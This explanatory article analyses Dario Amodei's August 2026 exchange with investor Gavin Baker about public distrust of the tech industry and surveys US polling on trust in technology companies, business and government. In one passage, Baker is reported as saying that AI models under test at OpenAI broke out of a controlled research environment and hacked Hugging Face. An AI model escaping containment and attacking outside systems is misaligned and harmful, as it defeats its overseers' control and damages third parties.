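# Dario Amodei's August 2026 claim that people suspect the technology industry of looking for new ways to "screw them over"

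## What did Amodei say, and what was he answering?

On Saturday 15 August 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the public's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He said ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry, and suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He was replying to Gavin Baker, a technology investor, who had argued that Amodei's public warnings about AI were helping campaigns to ban data centers. Amodei rarely posts on social media, and outlets in the United States, India, Spain and China covered the exchange.

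Amodei trained as a physicist and has also worked as a biologist. According to Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant*, he was vice president of research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he left at the end of 2020 with the colleagues who became his cofounders at Anthropic. Anthropic makes the Claude models and, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models. By August 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, relayed a Bloomberg report that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025.

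Amodei is known for talking about the dangers of AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power", and that it is unclear whether our institutions are mature enough to handle it. The essay is a counterpart to his earlier *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about the good that AI could do.

Baker is the managing partner and chief investment officer of the hedge fund Atreides Management, and an early investor in SpaceX. He often appears on *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks, the Trump White House's former "AI czar", hosts with three other technology entrepreneurs and investors. Two weeks after the exchange with Amodei, Baker was circulating a six-part case for building data centers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, quickly amplified it, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026).

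### The "only private company" story

The quarrel began with a secondhand story on the *All-In* podcast episode of 14 August. The fullest record is *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), which translates the podcast remarks and the main posts into Chinese in order. Baker was describing how confident people inside Anthropic are. He said several people he trusts had told him that Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker called this the Anthropic maximalist vision, in which there would be only Anthropic and the world's governments. He said he would probably not bet on it, and joked that Anthropic was a long way from landing rockets. Sacks took the story as a bad sign about the company and compared the hubris to that of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Baker said he would advise Amodei never to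 say such a thing again.

Anthropic quickly denied it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, calling the story "completely false". Douglas accused whoever had told Baker of lying, and posted a passage from Amodei's January essay that treats the concentration of economic power as a danger. He also complained that the people spreading such stories will argue both that Anthropic has no lasting advantage over its rivals and that it might outlast every other company on earth. Sasha de Marigny, the company's chief brand and communications officer, wrote that Amodei had never said it and called the claim "complete and utter nonsense".

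Amodei's reply did not mention the alleged remark. Sacks pointed this out on 17 August, arguing that Amodei could easily have denied the account if it was wrong. That is a fair observation but weak evidence. Baker heard the story second-hand from people he did not name. The two employees who denied it cannot know everything their chief executive has said in private. Baker thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight", which Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* described as a retraction. The remark is best treated as an unconfirmed rumour, and the later argument about trust does not depend on it.

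### Baker's post on X

After thanking Douglas, Baker turned to what he called the larger issue. He wrote that many serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story. They believed it, he said, because it fitted Amodei's public statements that AI could endanger humanity in several ways, could concentrate economic power to an extreme degree, and therefore needs careful regulation.

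Baker accepted that the risks might be real and that Amodei was arguing in good faith, but he objected to the remedy and its side effects. He wrote that anyone who thinks AI may be dangerous can either use regulation to concentrate it in the hands of a few chosen companies and politicians, or distribute it widely. Baker preferred to distribute it widely, with as many AI systems as possible, to raise the chance that one of them would share his values.

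Baker then argued that Amodei had already "lost the argument" about regulation. In July, AI models under test at OpenAI had broken out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Baker said that an open-source model had been the only remedy, and that this had probably ended any chance of strict regulation in the near term. He added that essentially every large company except Anthropic had signed a letter from Huang. Xataka described the letter as a request that the US government not severely restrict the most advanced models, and reported that Amazon had not signed it.

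Baker wrote that the warnings had failed to win regulation but were a great help to efforts to ban data centers in the United States. He suspected that campaigners would soon run advertisements using clips of Amodei describing how dangerous AI could be. Baker offered no evidence for either claim, naming no ban that the warnings had helped to pass and no campaign that had used such a clip. He worried that fewer data centers would mean less AI, which would lower the odds of the future he hoped for, in which AI helps to cure most diseases and people live long lives in abundance.

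Baker therefore wrote that Amodei "should make an effort to be a more positive advocate for his own industry", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026). His reasons were that Amodei was about to run one of the most important public companies in the world and that the push for regulation had failed, at least for now. He added a tactical reason, which was that if AI did turn out to need regulating, Amodei would make the case better for having once been open to the alternative.

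### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered in two long posts. In the first, he thanked Baker for an "especially thoughtful exchange" and discussed regulation. He rejected the choice between concentrating AI and distributing it as false, and argued that good rules can restrain the frontier AI companies while leaving room for smaller rivals.

The other post dealt with messaging. Amodei denied that his had been "disproportionately negative" and described it as "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". He had written one major essay on each. He wrote that he keeps bringing up the benefits even in interviews about risk, but that the short clips that circulate afterwards lean towards the gloomy parts because those get clicks. He explained that he had written *Machines of Loving Grace* because he felt the industry was not painting an inspiring enough picture of what AI could do. Most of that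 essay argues that medicine could cure the majority of human diseases within five to ten years. He had a personal reason for urgency, since his father died of hepatitis C a few years before the arrival of a drug that cures 95% of patients.

The paragraph on trust came next. Willison (2026), a programmer with a long-running blog, quoted it in full the next day. Amodei begins by conceding that the public has a negative view of AI, which he calls "a big problem". But he denies that this view is "primarily caused by me or any other AI leader warning about AI's risks". The word "primarily" leaves room for the warnings to have done some of the damage. Baker had written only that the warnings helped the campaigns against data centers, not that they caused the public's whole attitude to AI, so both men could be right.

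Amodei names distrust as the cause instead of the warnings. He writes that "ordinary people don't trust companies, governments, or the tech industry" and that they "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over". The "we" includes Amodei among the suspects, but he does not say whether he thinks the suspicion is fair. "Always" describes a standing expectation that people would bring to whatever the industry offered them next, which makes AI companies' own conduct a smaller part of the explanation than it might be.

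He says the causes of this distrust "go back decades" and that AI is "just the latest iteration of it". He names no event, company or year, but the claim can still be partly checked. If he is right, the distrust is older than both chatbots and the techlash, the turn of public and political opinion against large technology companies that began around 2017, less than a decade before his claim.

Amodei also says that some people have urged Anthropic to run a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin", but he does not believe this will win trust back. He seems to be referring to a real episode. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in the American technology publication The Information, describes a closed meeting with investors and advisers earlier in the year. A director proposed an image campaign like those Microsoft and Facebook ran in their heyday, built around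 AI's promise in areas such as drug discovery. Amodei refused on the spot, saying that this was how people used to do it but that AI raised a more existential question. In July, during the football World Cup, Anthropic instead ran a television advertisement that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones, and a voice telling viewers that people must ask hard questions about AI.

Amodei writes that the promise that AI will cure cancer is now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people think it deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer", he says. He therefore thinks the most accurate criticism is that AI companies, including Anthropic, have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. "That is totally on us", he writes, and suggests that Baker press this point instead of complaining about messaging.

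Amodei offered no evidence for this diagnosis, such as a poll or a study, and he wrote "I think" or "I don't think" six times in a paragraph of eight sentences. He also had an interest in the answer, because if the distrust is decades old, his warnings are mostly not to blame for it. The admission about undelivered promises seems less self-serving, since it is awkward for a chief executive to write shortly before his company goes public.

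Amodei closed by promising to talk up real results once Anthropic had them, and to keep speaking about the risks until then. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quoted his reason, which was that honesty is right on its merits and, for public trust, "no worse than, and may in fact be better than" playing the risks down. Baker replied about twenty minutes later. He agreed that the best thing the industry could do was cure cancer, and he praised Amodei for arguing in public, which he thought was a good way to build trust. But he held to his main point that, given human psychology, even an equal balance between risk and opportunity might lean too far towards risk.

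### What kind of distrust

People can distrust an organisation for different reasons. Research on the subject usually starts from a 1995 article by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. They found three separate grounds for trusting an organisation: the belief that it can do what it says (ability), that it means well by you (benevolence), and that it keeps to honest rules (integrity).

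A person can easily hold some of these beliefs without the others. Suppose a bank's app never fails and the bank always honours its contracts, but its managers have designed the fees so that forgetful customers pay the most. Those customers have good reason to trust the bank's competence and integrity, but no reason to trust its goodwill.

Amodei's "screw them over" sentence is about goodwill: it describes a suspicion that those in charge are working against the interests of the people they deal with. People who doubted only the competence of AI companies would expect their products to disappoint. "Cooking up" implies a plan, and people who fear a plan already credit the planners with some skill. Doubt about integrity is closer to what he describes, since schemes often involve lies, and Amodei raises it two sentences later when he writes that most people find the cancer promise deceptive.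 But a company can also screw its customers over lawfully, with everything disclosed in the terms and conditions.

His remedy fits this diagnosis less well than he implies. A cure for cancer would be overwhelming proof of competence and would keep a promise, but whether people also took it as proof of goodwill would depend on other things, such as what the company charged for it.

### How the press retold it

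Some outlets narrowed Amodei's claim when they reported it. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, began its story by reporting that Amodei had said on Sunday that Americans distrust Big Tech. Amodei wrote about "ordinary people" and didn't mention a nationality or use the words "Big Tech". Common Dreams quoted him correctly further down the page. It also got the day wrong. The copy of the post in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) is dated Saturday, 15 August, and Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) also gives the day as Saturday.

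Big Tech means the largest technology companies, usually Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Writers often, but not always, include Anthropic. "The tech industry" is much broader, and Amodei listed it alongside companies of every kind and governments. Other headlines left out other parts of his list. The headline of TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* gave only governments as the suspects, though the article included companies as well. Fortune's headline on Ma's story kept companies and governments but dropped the tech industry.

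Amodei described distrust of technology companies as one case of a wider distrust. If he is right, people should also distrust other businesses and governments. Checking his claim therefore takes more than a few polls about half a dozen technology firms, which would be enough if he had written only about Big Tech.

Common Dreams also placed Amodei's words beside news of local opposition to data centers, which makes it look as though he was explaining that opposition. He did not mention data centers in either post. Baker had raised them, but Amodei answered the broader question of why the public dislikes AI. His explanation may well apply to local disputes over data centers, but he did not make that argument.

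## How many Americans distrust technology companies and their leaders?

In surveys from late 2025 and 2026, about 40% to 70% of Americans expressed distrust of technology companies or the people who run them. The range is wide mainly because pollsters word the question and answer choices differently. Few Americans express strong trust, whatever the wording.

### Large technology companies

In June 2026, 20% of American adults surveyed by the polling company Gallup had "a great deal" (9%) or "quite a lot" (11%) of confidence in "large technology companies", rather than some or very little. This is the lowest figure since Gallup added these companies to its yearly survey of confidence in American institutions in 2020. The figure was 32% that year, then 29%, 26%, 26%, 27% and 24% from 2021 to 2025. The 2026 results come from Gallup's *June Wave 1 Final Topline*, based on telephone interviews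 with 1,001 adults between 1 and 15 June.

Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that the share of Americans with very little or no confidence in technology companies rose from 32% to 41% in a year. No other institution on the list had a similar surge. The margin of error is about four points, so the drop in the share with high confidence, from 24% to 20%, could be chance, but the nine-point rise in distrust is almost certainly too large to be.

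Another 38% said they had "some" confidence, so 58% of adults have at least some confidence in these companies. The 20% figure therefore does not mean that the other 80% distrust them. Many of those who answered "some" may be wary, but they probably do not believe that the industry is always plotting against them.

The rest of Gallup's list helps test Amodei's wider claim that people also distrust companies and governments. Confidence in big business was 17% and in Congress 9%, both lower than for large technology companies. But small business ranked first among the 17 institutions, at 67%, ahead of the military, so Americans evidently distrust big companies rather than companies in general.

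People often like particular big companies, though. The consultancy Veleonis and the polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters in May. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (Veleonis, 2026) reports that voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by 20 points on average, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's X and xAI negatively, by 20 to 42 points. But *Big Tech is a Big No in the Battleground* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 66% of people in competitive congressional districts had an unfavourable opinion of "Big Tech", about the same as for AI companies (65%) and less than for social media companies (76%). The two polls covered different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but a question about "Big Tech" as a whole may well pick up feelings about Meta that people do not have about Apple.

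### Leaders, and companies that work on AI

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, asked 1,754 adults between 16 and 23 November how much confidence they had in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interest. Only 4% had a great deal of confidence and 29% a fair amount, while 45% had little and 22% none, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), a report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com.

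The resulting 33% roughly tied with elected officials' 32% for last place among the groups Pew Research Center asked about, although Pew described it as lower than for the other groups. Business leaders got 38%, and the military got about 75%.

The 33% doesn't show that people trust technology leaders more than technology companies, because Pew's "fair amount" is an easier answer to give than Gallup's "quite a lot". This can make a large difference. In Pew's survey, 52% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in journalists, while in Gallup's only 17% had high confidence in newspapers and 14% in television news. It is more sensible to compare groups within one survey, or answers to the same question in different years.

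The largest of these surveys on AI is Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which asked 5,119 adults in February how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none. The share with not too much or none was also 59% in August 2024.

Gallup and Bentley University ask a similar question about businesses in general, which would include a bank that runs a chatbot as well as the company that built it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above 2023 and 2024. This is roughly consistent with Pew's finding of little change between 2024 and 2026, since surveys in those two years would have missed a small rise and fall in between.

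*National AI Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, reports more distrust in an online poll of 2,257 likely voters in November 2025. Asked whether they trusted the technology companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety", 12% said they did, 70% said they did not and 19% were unsure. Demand Progress campaigns on this subject, which is a reason for caution, but the question is fairly plain. The distrust figure is probably higher partly because the poll had no middle option, so people with "some" confidence had to choose a side or say they were unsure.

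### Which questions are about goodwill?

Amodei's claim was about goodwill, which most of these questions don't measure separately. Gallup's confidence question measures a general mood, and a person might answer "very little" because of a data leak, a political grudge or a phone that keeps crashing. YouGov's question of 13 November is equally broad. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) covers the leaders of "major AI companies", and "in general" leaves people free to think of competence, honesty or intentions.

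The word "responsibly" is only a little more specific. People who think AI companies are careless would give the same answer as people who think they are greedy, but only the second group doubts the companies' goodwill. Demand Progress came closer to measuring that doubt by asking about priorities, since a company that gives safety too low a priority is presumably putting something else, such as profit, above it.

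Pew's November question is the best neutral measure of goodwill here. Acting in the public's best interest is close to what research on trust calls benevolence, and 67% of adults had little or no confidence that technology leaders would do it. But the question doesn't distinguish between people who think these leaders don't care about them and people who make the stronger charge that "they are cooking up some new way to screw us over".

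The July question that Boudreau reports is the closest to Amodei's sentence. People in the competitive districts were asked to choose between two statements about the chief executives of Big Tech, social media and AI companies. In the first, they are a "corrupt elite" who profit from harmful, addictive products, manipulate politics and enrich themselves "at everyone else's expense". In the second, they are successful entrepreneurs who have built popular products and created jobs. Of those asked, 65% chose the first statement and 22% chose the second.

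The 65% probably overstates how many Americans hold the suspicion Amodei describes, partly because the wording is loaded. The hostile statement combines at least four accusations, and a person who accepts only the one about addictive products may still choose it. The statements also aren't opposites, because an entrepreneur can build a popular product and corrupt politics. Navigator Research, which ran the poll, is a progressive group that tests political messages, and the poll covered competitive districts rather than the whole country. But a margin of almost three to one is hard to explain by wording alone, which suggests that the suspicion is at least common.

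### How young adults rated nine leaders

On 13 August, the business channel CNBC published a poll in which Americans aged 18 to 34 rated Amodei and eight other leaders by name. Generation Lab, a company that studies young people, had collected the 1,088 responses earlier that month. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", with the answers "trust" and "don't trust".

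| Leader | Company | Trust (%) | Don't trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35 | 65 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31 | 69 |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30 | 70 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29 | 71 |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26 to 29 | about 70 |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26 | 74 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24 | 76 |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21 | 79 |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19 | 81 |

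The "trust" column comes from TechSpot, which placed Huang between Zuckerberg and Pichai without giving his number. The "don't trust" column combines Wilkins's figures with those in Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* puts distrust of Altman at about 75%, level with Amodei and Pichai. That looks like an error, because Wilkins reports 69%, which is also what remains after subtracting the 31% who trust Altman in TechSpot's figures.

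For every leader with two exact figures, they add up to 100. So either the poll had no "don't know" option, or CNBC left those answers out of its percentages. Without that option, people who had never heard of Karp or Amodei still had to judge them.

There were probably many such people. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey 2026) reports a March survey of 2,187 registered voters. At least 92% had heard of each of the five Big Tech firms and 74% had heard of OpenAI, but only 47% had heard of Anthropic. (Just 1.8% claimed to know a company that the researchers had made up, so people seem to have answered honestly.) Younger voters knew the AI companies better than older ones did. Pew found in February that only 6% of adults used Claude, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT. Anthropic was in the news a great deal between March and August, which may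 have made it better known, but people usually know a company better than its chief executive.

The 76% of young adults who chose "don't trust" in CNBC's poll may have formed a poor opinion of Amodei or may simply assume the worst of any AI executive, and the poll cannot show which. Suppose that half of the young adults polled did not know who he was. If everyone in that half chose "don't trust", only 52% of those who did know him distrusted him. If four in five of that half chose it, the figure among those who knew him was 72%. Distrust of any AI executive would arguably be better evidence for Amodei's claim, since suspecting a stranger because of his industry is much like the standing distrust he described. But "don't trust" can also mean only "I have no reason to trust this person".

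The Veleonis poll is another reason not to read much into Amodei's seventh place. It measured each leader's net rating (positive views minus negative ones) among registered voters of all ages. Nadella scored -3, Amodei -33, Altman -51 and Zuckerberg -66. Amodei was well ahead of Altman, though he was behind him in CNBC's poll. Age may explain part of the reversal, and the form of the question may explain more. People who don't know a leader tend to say they distrust him if they have to choose, but if they can decline to give an opinion, his net rating stays closer to zero. Both polls ranked Nadella first, and in both, every leader rated got more negative responses than positive ones.

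When Veleonis asked which of eight companies voters trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Google came first among the companies, with 10%.

### Age and party

Young adults distrust technology companies the most. In Gallup's June poll, 57% of those aged 18 to 34 had very little or no confidence in large technology companies, compared with 43% of those aged 35 to 54 and 29% of those aged 55 and over. High confidence varied much less, from 16% in the youngest group to 23% in the oldest. The main difference is that older people were more likely to answer "some" instead of "very little".

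Young Americans' trust in how businesses use AI is also falling quickly. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of 18- to 34-year-olds believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI.

Young people's low opinion extends beyond technology. In Gallup's June poll, 63% of those aged 18 to 34 had very little or no confidence in big business, and 58% had very little or none in Congress. This supports Amodei's view that distrust of the tech industry is part of a broader distrust, at least for this age group.

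The split by party is just as large. In the same poll, 29% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats had high confidence in large technology companies, while 24% of Republicans, 44% of independents and 53% of Democrats had very little or none. Democrats were also more distrustful than Republicans when Demand Progress asked about safety (78% to 58%), but on that question most Republicans were distrustful too.

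A few years earlier, Republicans had less confidence in technology companies than Democrats did. Gallup (2021) found that Republicans' confidence in large technology companies had fallen from 35% to 17% in a single year, and Gallup still found Democrats more confident than Republicans in 2024. Morning Consult (2025) linked the later shift to politics. Technology bosses openly courted Donald Trump after he won the 2024 election, and Democrats' trust in Silicon Valley had dropped from 51% in 2023 to 43% by September 2025. Republicans' trust had risen to 39%, up 12 points since 2021, when the major social media companies removed Trump.

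These swings fit poorly with the word "always" in Amodei's post. If people held a fixed suspicion of the industry, their answers would not depend so much on which politicians its leaders were seen with. Gallup is probably measuring, in part, which political side people think the companies are on. Siding with the other party is a reason to doubt the companies' goodwill, but that doubt moves from one party's supporters to the other's as the alliances change.

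### Using products from companies you don't trust

AI use has grown fast while trust has stayed low or fallen. In August 2024, Pew found that 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot. In February 2026, 49% said they used one, although the new question excluded people who had tried one once and given up. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Daily personal use rose from 15% to 21% between April and November 2025, according to NORC (2026), a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

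People can suspect technology companies and still use their products, so widespread use doesn't show that the survey answers are wrong. Only 28% of Americans have high confidence in banks, according to Gallup, but nearly all Americans keep their money in one.

Many people who use AI do not trust the big technology companies to manage its development. In July, YouGov polled about 1,200 adults for the Little Tech Association, a lobby of some 200 smaller technology companies with an interest in showing that the giants are unpopular. Babli's *71% מהאמריקאים*, an Israeli account of the poll, reports that 72% had used AI in the past three months, and over 60% of those users had had a good experience. Fewer than 20% trusted the big technology companies to manage the development of AI. Even if everyone who trusted the companies had used AI, more than half of the adults polled must have used it without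 that trust.

Part of the explanation is that use depends mostly on whether the product works. A person can find that a chatbot writes good cover letters and still suspect that its maker will sell their data or raise the price once they depend on it. Among the chatbot users in Pew's February survey, 61% said that it helped their productivity. Confidence in the companies did not improve as the number of users grew, which suggests that usefulness alone does little for trust. (It is possible that new users warmed to the companies while everyone else cooled.)

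People also use AI without relying on it much. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as accepting vulnerability, and someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email is hardly vulnerable. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 51% of Americans said they used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its output most or almost all of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, described this in The National's *Survey shows young Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* (2026) as adoption with "deep hesitation, not deep trust". This explanation has limits, because some uses do make people vulnerable. In Pew's survey, 42% of chatbot users had used one for medical advice and 20% for emotional support.

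Some people have little choice about using AI. Sixty per cent of adults told Pew they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots, and those summaries appear whether or not people want them. Among chatbot users with a paid job, 63% used one for tasks at work, where an employer or the need to keep up with colleagues may make it hard to refuse.

Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. About half of adults told Pew that they did not use them, and 54% of these non-users gave concern about their personal information as a major reason, while 45% cited doubts about accuracy. The most common major reason was lack of interest, at 60%. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

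## Does the distrust go back decades?

In the United States, distrust of the federal government and big business is decades old, as Amodei said, but distrust of technology companies is much more recent. Polls that repeat the same question every year show that most Americans thought well of these companies until about 2017.

### Institutions in general

Almost every year since 1979, Gallup has asked Americans about their confidence in the same nine institutions: Congress, the Supreme Court, the military, public schools, banks, big business, organized labor, newspapers and organized religion. In 1979, an average of 48% had high confidence in them. The Washington Times (2023) quotes Gallup as saying the average held near 45% in the 1980s and was closer to 40% in the 1990s. By June 2026 it was 27%, one point above the record low of 2023.

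Most of the decline came in a few steep drops. According to Gallup, confidence fell sharply in the early 1980s and again in the early 1990s, and partly recovered each time. It fell further in the mid-2000s, around the Great Recession, and kept falling for nine years after 2007. It rose in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but had lost that gain by 2022. Gallup's likely causes include recessions, the Iraq War, abuse by clergy and the Supreme Court's ruling on abortion. None of these involves a technology company, which supports Amodei's view that people were distrustful before AI.

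But the average also covers institutions that Amodei did not mention. Gallup's yearly figures show that the average fell by almost 14 points between 1998 and 2026, and organized religion accounts for about a fifth of that fall, slightly more than banks and big business together. Someone who lost faith in the church after the abuse scandals doesn't necessarily suspect companies of anything. Confidence in the military fell by only three points, and confidence in organized labor was 26% in both years.

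### Government

Pew Research Center's series on trust in the federal government begins in 1958, when about three-quarters of Americans trusted the government to do what is right always or most of the time. Trust fell through the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, to around 30% by the end of the 1970s. It partly recovered in the 1980s and rose again after the September 2001 attacks, but it has not been above 30% since 2007. Pew asks about doing "what is right", which is closer to goodwill and integrity than the confidence Gallup asks about, so this series is good evidence for Amodei's claim.

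Gallup's figures for Congress are even lower. High confidence in it fell from 28% in 1998 to 9% in 2026. Confidence in the presidency fell from 53% to 27% over the same period, but that number depends heavily on who is president. In June 2026, it was 74% among Republicans and 4% among Democrats. Dislike of the other party can't fully explain the distrust of Congress, because only 14% of Republicans had high confidence in it even though their own party controlled both houses.

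Many Americans have also long suspected officials of dishonesty. Axios' *89% of Americans say government corruption is widespread* (2026) reports that this share, measured by Gallup, rose ten points in a year, mostly because of Democrats. But it had already ranged from 72% to 79% between 2010 and 2025, under presidents of both parties. The Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* (2026) found that trust in the federal government was low but stable between May 2025 and March 2026. Some people who already distrusted the government may therefore have become more willing to call it corrupt.

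### Big business

Few Americans have had high confidence in big business for as long as Gallup has asked about it. The share was 15% in June 2025, among the lowest readings since 1973, according to Gallup's *How Do Americans Feel About Business?*, but it had not been above 30% since 1998. It fell from 28% to 20% between June 2001 and June 2002, a year in which the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The share with high confidence in banks fell much further, from 49% in 2006 to 22% in 2009, after the financial crisis.

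Answers to other poll questions suggest that opinion of big business was better until recently. In 2012, 58% of Americans told Gallup they had a positive view of it, and by August 2025 only 37% did. So "decades" is right for business, but a good part of the hostility has built up since 2012. The distrust also applies only to large companies, as confidence in small business was ten points higher in 2026 than in 1998.

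### Technology companies

Every August since 2001, Gallup has asked Americans how positively they view about two dozen business sectors, including the "computer industry" and the "internet industry". In 2012, 73% viewed the computer industry positively, the highest share for any of the 25 sectors. Marketplace (2012), a business radio programme, quoted Gallup's Frank Newport describing such an industry as "revered by the average American".

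The table shows the industry ratings from Gallup (2024) beside the share of people with high confidence in big business and in Congress, which Gallup measures in a separate poll each summer.

| Year | Computer industry, positive (%) | Internet industry, positive (%) | Internet industry, negative (%) | Confidence in big business (%) | Confidence in Congress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 67 | 44 | 27 | 28 | 26 |
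| 2007 | 61 | 54 | 19 | 18 | 14 |
| 2012 | 73 | 55 | 20 | 21 | 13 |
| 2015 | 69 | 60 | 16 | 21 | 8 |
| 2017 | 75 | 59 | 18 | 21 | 12 |
| 2018 | 60 | 45 | 27 | 25 | 11 |
| 2021 | 51 | 35 | 40 | 18 | 12 |
| 2024 | 52 | 36 | 40 | 16 | 9 |

Between 2001 and 2015, Congress lost more than two-thirds of its support while the internet industry became more popular. This is hard to reconcile with suspicion of whatever the tech industry offers next. Each industry rating is based on only about 500 interviews, with a margin of error of about six points, but the trend doesn't depend on a single year. Gallup reported at the time that positive views of the internet industry averaged 46% from 2001 to 2005 and 52% from 2006 to 2014, then reached 60% in 2015.

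Pew Research Center asked a different question and found the same goodwill in 2015, when 71% of Americans said that technology companies had a positive effect on the way things were going in the country and 17% said negative. By 2019 these figures were 50% and 33%, according to Jocelyn Kiley's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact on the U.S.* Even then, Americans viewed technology companies more favorably than corporations in general. Pew reported that majorities saw a negative effect from corporations and the news media.

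### When and why opinion turned

The sharpest drop in Gallup's polling came between August 2017 and August 2018, when the computer industry lost 15 points and the internet industry 14. Gallup did not ask people for their reasons, but suggested that the cause might be bad publicity about users' privacy and the flow of news online. The timing fits, since the scandal over how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data began in March 2018.

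The drop also looks larger than it was because 2017 was an unusually good year for almost every industry. The average rating across all sectors reached a record 49% that year, then returned to a more normal 43%. Compared with 2016, the computer industry had lost only six points by 2018 and the internet industry eight. Pew did not ask its question in 2017 and still found a fall of 21 points over four years. The techlash in public opinion was therefore real, but it probably developed over two or three years rather than one.

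The internet industry's positive rating fell again between 2020 and 2021, from 49% to 35%. Gallup's *Image Ratings of Several U.S. Industries Tumble* (2021) attributes most of that year's declines across industries to Republicans, who had just lost the White House. Gallup thought they might also resent companies for taking sides on racial justice and voting rights. Republicans' rating of the internet industry fell by 18 points, but their average rating of all industries fell by almost as much (16 points).

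Democrats' answers that year are better evidence about attitudes to technology, because they rated the average industry four points higher than in 2020 but the internet industry eight points lower. They also rated the computer industry nine points higher, so they hadn't turned against technology as a whole. Partisanship alone doesn't easily explain the internet industry's lower rating, since it fell even among people whose party had just won.

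Some of the techlash was part of a general souring on business. Between 2017 and 2024, the computer and internet industries each lost 23 points, while the average for all sectors fell by 12. By this rough measure, about half of their fall was not specific to technology. The general mood has not improved since. Pew Research Center's *On the Country's 250th Anniversary, the American People Are in a Sour Mood* (2026) reports that most Americans surveyed over the year to June 2026 were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country.

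The pandemic and the inflation that followed explain less of the fall in public favour for technology than for some other industries. The Washington Times (2022) quotes Gallup's finding that much of the decline for computers and the internet came before the pandemic, whereas groceries, property and cars lost favour mostly after it began.

### Why do people still like the "computer industry"?

In August 2025, 59% of Americans viewed the computer industry positively, one point behind the top-rated industry in Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. Two months earlier, only 24% had high confidence in large technology companies. The figures differ by 35 points, though "the computer industry" and "large technology companies" sound like much the same thing.

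Much of the gap comes from the wording of the questions, because it is easier to have a positive view of something than to have "quite a lot" of confidence in it. Gallup asked both questions about big business that summer, and 37% had a positive view while 15% had high confidence, a difference of 22 points. The same drop would take the computer industry from 59% to 37%, which is still well above 24%, so the wording probably explains more than half of the gap but not all of it.

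The names also bring different things to mind. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens, asked how various technologies had affected people's own lives. 72% said computers had a positive effect, compared with 65% for smartphones, 35% for social media and 30% for AI. People who hear "computer industry" may well think of the laptop on their desk, while those who hear "large technology companies" may think of Facebook or ChatGPT. The word "large" itself also makes people view the companies less favorably, given that 95% of Americans view small business positively.

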